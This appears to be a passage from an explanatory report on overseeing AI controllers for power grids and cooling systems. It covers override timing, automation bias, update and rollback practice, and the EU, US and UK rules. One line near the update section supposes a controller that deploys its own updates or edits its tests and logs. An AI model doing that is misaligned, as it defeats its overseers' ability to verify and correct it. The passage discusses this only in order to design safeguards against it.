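An error-free trial, like an error-free test set, only puts an upper limit on the error rate. If serious errors occur independently at a constant rate, a trial of T years without one shows, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below about 3/T a year. For a three-month trial, the length of each BCOOLER trial, that limit would be about 12 serious errors a year. Showing that the rate is below one every ten years would take about 30 error-free years.

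For this reason, the limits in the narrow stage should depend on how much harm one mistake could do. Suppose a grid holds 500 MW of reserve and a new controller may change the output of a group of batteries by at most 50 MW. Its worst mistake would use a tenth of the reserve. If the limit were 400 MW, its worst mistake would be as serious as losing a large generator, however good the controller's record. The operator in the Chinese data-centre trial similarly handed over a few cooling units at a time.

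### Which thresholds exist

Published sources offer very few numbers for these decisions. *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026), guidance from Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, asks companies to take measures proportionate to the risk. Ofgem explains that fixed rules would have to cover every eventuality, which is very difficult when the technology changes so fast. It also says the overall uncertainty of an AI component may be impossible to calculate, so the surrounding system has to provide much of the reliability.

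*Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, an Idaho National Laboratory paper by Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025), relates how far a task can be automated to its consequences. An energy report for a customer can tolerate more automation, while autonomous grid protection may need a fallback and conditions for manual control. This comparison shows which uses need more caution, but not how much evidence each requires.

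In *AI systems in the energy sector*, a 2026 study in the *International Journal of Electrical Power & Energy Systems*, Heymann, Huang and colleagues compare the risks of AI systems by scoring them on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a failure could harm people, and weighting the answers by importance. They ranked six systems used in electricity transmission. When they varied the weights at random, four systems kept their rank and the other two had a less than 20 percent chance of moving by one place. The ranking is therefore stable, but it does not show that even the lowest-risk system is safe enough. Regulators could apply cut-off values to the scores, but they would have to choose those values themselves.

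A common scale may come from SAFERai.power, a framework of autonomy levels, guardrails and tiers of use. EPRI and more than 25 founding members plan the framework, according to T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*.

Until then, the length of shadow running, the share of planted errors that operators must catch and the acceptable number of filter corrections remain open. The owner should set these values before the trial starts, because a company that has already spent money on the project can easily find excuses for a disappointing result.

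### When a person can intervene in time

A human override works only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time to damage

The cooling loop described earlier holds 50 tonnes of water. Suppose the water can warm by 2.8°C before the operator has to shut down servers. The table compares two faults in that loop with the Iberian blackout of 2025. The response times are invented, and those for Iberia are deliberately generous.

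| | Loop short of 100 kW of cooling | Loop short of 1,000 kW | Iberian voltage collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 2 minutes | 2 minutes | 5 seconds |
| Understand | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 15 seconds |
| Act | 2 minutes | 2 minutes | 10 seconds |
| Total response | 9 minutes | 9 minutes | 30 seconds |
| Time available | About 98 minutes | About 10 minutes | 27 seconds |

A person dealing with the smaller cooling fault has time to check a second thermometer and call a colleague, but in the larger one a single wrong guess about the cause would use up the margin. In Iberia, 27 seconds passed between the first large transformer trip and the loss of the last link to France. Even an implausibly quick operator would have been too late, let alone one who had to telephone a power station.

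People could still have influenced the outcome earlier, by updating the rules on voltage control in previous years or by connecting more shunt reactors in the half hour after the first oscillation. People control fast events mainly through what they decide beforehand, such as relay thresholds, reserves and the range within which a controller may act.

To know when to override the controller, an operator also needs information that does not come from it. The UK government describes an operator who is formally responsible for network security but cannot meaningfully scrutinise an AI system that processes thousands of variables per second. If the control room shows only the controller's own state estimate, and that estimate is wrong, the operator will have no reason to intervene. A few independent meters on the most important lines would help more than a detailed explanation of the controller's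 reasoning.

### The case against approving every action

Human approval can introduce errors as well as remove them. Suppose an operator stops 60 percent of a controller's wrong actions but also rejects 5 percent of its correct ones. The table shows the result for 1,000 proposed actions.

| | Controller wrong 2% of the time | Controller wrong 0.2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions stopped | 12 | 1.2 |
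| Wrong actions approved | 8 | 0.8 |
| Correct actions rejected | 49 | About 50 |
| Approval is worthwhile if a wrong action does at least | 4 times the harm of a rejected correct one | 42 times the harm |

Human approval becomes harder to justify as the controller improves, because the operator has fewer errors to catch but still makes mistakes. It can still be worthwhile when a wrong action would do far more harm than rejecting a correct one. If a wrong switching action could black out a city and rejecting a correct one would only waste some fuel, the ratio of the two harms is far above 42. In an emergency, however, rejecting a correct action may itself cause the blackout, and approval then does more harm than good, even without counting the delay.

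The number of decisions is also growing. According to the UK government, Britain's system operator issued over 200,000 balancing instructions in June 2025, ten times as many as in December 2023. Someone who has to approve a constant stream of instructions will probably stop examining each one.

A reasonable compromise is to approve responses in advance. Grid companies already do this with remedial action schemes, which respond to specified faults with actions that engineers chose beforehand. A controller could propose such responses the day before, when people have hours to test them, and carry them out within seconds if the fault happens. However, a fault may occur for which no response has been approved.

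### Over-reliance and loss of skill

The 60 percent in the example depends on the operator being attentive. Experiments suggest that a reliable machine makes people less attentive. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave students a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right and some without. Students with the aid responded to about 59 percent of the events it failed to point out, compared with 97 percent for students without it. When the aid's recommendation was wrong, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though accurate instruments in front of them showed the error.

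Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, found that people with several tasks to do were worse at noticing automation failures when the automation's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. A controller that works well for months in a busy control room creates these conditions, so operators may be less likely to notice when it fails.

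Skills can also fade unevenly. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) reports a simulator test of 16 airline pilots. Their hand-flying was mostly intact, but they had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Similarly, a control-room operator might remember how to open a switch but be unable to work out which one to open.

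Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared examinations done without AI at four Polish clinics before and after the clinics introduced it. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of patients before and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

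These rates come from aviation and medicine and should not be applied directly to grid operators, who have different training and work in teams. The direction of the effect is still a good reason to measure it among grid operators. During the advice stage, a company can have operators write down their own choice before they see the recommendation, and can plant wrong recommendations in simulator drills. Ofgem advises companies to consider a lack of trust as well as overconfidence, since an operator who rejects every recommendation provides no useful check either.

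Regular manual operation reduces energy savings only slightly. If a learned controller saves 10 percent of a plant's energy and staff run the plant the old way one day in 14, the average saving falls to 9.3 percent. That day also lets staff compare the two methods again.

### A controller that changes after approval

Unlike a fixed program, a self-optimising controller may change the day after an engineer approves it. Engineers retrained BCOOLER daily, so a three-month trial involved about 90 versions. Heymann and colleagues include such retraining among their risk criteria because it could complicate documentation and make compliance harder to track. The UK government notes that continuous change challenges the usual practice of testing a system and then deploying it, and gives the example of a routine update that subtly shifts how batteries across a region operate.

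*AI Change Management for Utilities*, a blog post by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, warns that a supplier can change how an AI tool behaves without affecting the "baseline" that North American grid companies keep under a security standard called CIP-010. The baseline covers items such as operating systems, installed software and open network ports. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, all of these can stay the same while the tool starts giving different advice.

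Version control is the first safeguard. Each version of the system needs a permanent identifier linked to its model, training data, objective, constraints and test results, and the log must record which version made each decision. Otherwise, investigators may not be able to reproduce a bad decision a week later.

Every update also needs new tests, but tests miss some faults. Suppose one update in ten is faulty and the tests miss 5 percent of the faulty ones. Each update then has a 0.5 percent chance of putting a faulty version into service. The chance of this happening at least once in a year is about 6 percent with monthly updates and 84 percent with daily updates. Updating less often reduces this risk but leaves the controller with an older model, which may be inaccurate if sensors have drifted or technicians have cleaned the equipment. The tests should include some new cases each time,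 because developers who keep adjusting a model until it passes the same tests may fit it to those particular cases.

Engineers can also limit how much an update may change the system's decisions. They can run the old and new versions on a fixed set of situations, including emergencies, and compare what each decides. An update might need full review, for example, if it moves any setpoint by more than 0.5°C. Limiting changes to the model's internal numbers instead is of little use, since a small change in them can have a large effect on its actions. Each new version has to be compared with the last one that people fully reviewed. If it is compared only with the version before it, twelve updates could move a setpoint by 6°C without triggering a review.

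Rollback means returning to an earlier version when a new one performs badly. The earlier version has to be ready to run, and engineers should first check it against current conditions, because it may predate a new line or a recalibrated sensor. A simple fallback controller can run the equipment while they do this. Rollback does not reverse physical effects, such as a battery that the faulty version drained. Engineers should also set aside the data from the faulty period until they understand it, or the next version may learn from corrupted readings.

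The controller should not be able to put its own updates into service. If it can also edit its tests or its log, none of these safeguards is reliable.

### The European Union's rules

The EU AI Act is the main binding law written specifically for AI in this area. Its Annex III classes an AI system as high-risk if its maker intends it as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's introductory text describes these components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but that the infrastructure can function without, such as systems for monitoring water pressure.

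A learned safety filter for a power line would probably qualify, but a program that schedules a battery for profit probably would not. A learned dispatch controller is harder to classify because it both runs the system and keeps that system within limits. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on classification, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

Companies that supply high-risk systems must manage risks, document the systems, make them keep logs and design them so that people can oversee and stop them. The Act also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Companies that use these systems must monitor how they work and assign competent people to oversee them. A company that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. For a large company,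 the limit is whichever amount is higher.

These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The duties for Annex III systems now begin on 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law, they begin on 2 August 2028.

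The Act partly provides for systems that keep learning. A substantial change normally requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. Changes that the supplier defined in advance and included in the first assessment do not count as substantial. A supplier could therefore seek approval for a range of updates, such as monthly retraining with a stated limit on how many decisions may change. This is sensible if the range is narrow, but a vague description would let a controller change a great deal without a new assessment.

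### Rules in North America and Britain

No comparable law applies to American grid companies. Stewart and colleagues found no widespread regulation of AI in the electric sector in September 2025 and expected standards to lag behind its adoption. NERC's reliability standards are mandatory but technology-neutral. They require certified human operators in the control-room posts that carry out reliability tasks, so a company cannot leave those posts empty even if it has a capable automated controller. NERC is also a founding member of SAFERai.power. States can examine utilities' use of AI directly, as in New York's audit, but an audit does not itself set a technical standard.

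In Britain, Ofgem considers its existing rules adequate for now. Its guidance describes good practice and supplements binding licence conditions and general law. Ignoring the guidance does not in itself breach a licence condition, but a supplier can breach one if its AI treats customers unfairly. The UK government issued its call for evidence on 8 September 2026, with replies due by 6 November. The call creates no duties, but a strategy that may lead to changes in regulation or legislation is due to follow.

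Cyber-security agencies from seven countries also published joint advice, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. CISA lists models that drift over time and bypassed safety processes among the main risks. The principles include continuous testing and human oversight. New Zealand's NCSC, one of the agencies, says they "encourage" owners to act on the principles.

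| Rule or document | Binding? | Who has duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex III | Yes, from 2 December 2027 | Suppliers and users of high-risk systems |
| NERC reliability standards | Yes, though not written for AI | Registered grid companies |
| British licence conditions | Yes, though not written for AI | Licensed energy companies |
| Ofgem's AI guidance | No | – |
| UK call for evidence | No | – |
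| Joint cyber-security principles | No | – |
| SAFERai.power | No, still in development | – |

### Who answers for harm

Companies and people remain responsible for what an automated controller does, because the controller cannot pay damages or lose a licence. Ofgem states that organisations are accountable for the consequences of using AI, both internally and for their users. Under NERC's standards, the registered company is responsible for a violation whether an employee or a program caused it.

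A company that owes a duty to a regulator may not have to compensate customers. In *CPS Energy v. ERCOT* (2023), a case arising from the February 2021 freeze, the Texas Supreme Court ruled that ERCOT has sovereign immunity, which shields it from most claims for damages. Many American utilities also have approved terms that make them liable for outages only in cases of serious misconduct. A household that loses power because of a badly tested controller could therefore have no one it can successfully sue.

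European law gives injured people a clearer claim against the maker. The revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, in products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants must show a defect, harm and the link between them, but not that the maker was careless. A maker can also be liable for a defect caused by an update under its control. The directive covers injury and damage to private property, so a factory that only loses a day's production would need another legal basis for its claim.

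Tracing the cause will often be the hardest part. The UK government notes that an incident may result from hundreds of programs reacting to the same signal rather than from any single decision. Even with one controller, the fault may lie in the supplier's model, the utility's data or an operator's approval. Stewart and colleagues point out that AI creates risks that utilities, suppliers and regulators share, and that small utilities often lack the bargaining power to make suppliers change their products. A contract should therefore state who may update the model, who keeps the logs and who pays if an update causes damage. It should also ensure that the utility can keep operating if the supplier goes out of business.
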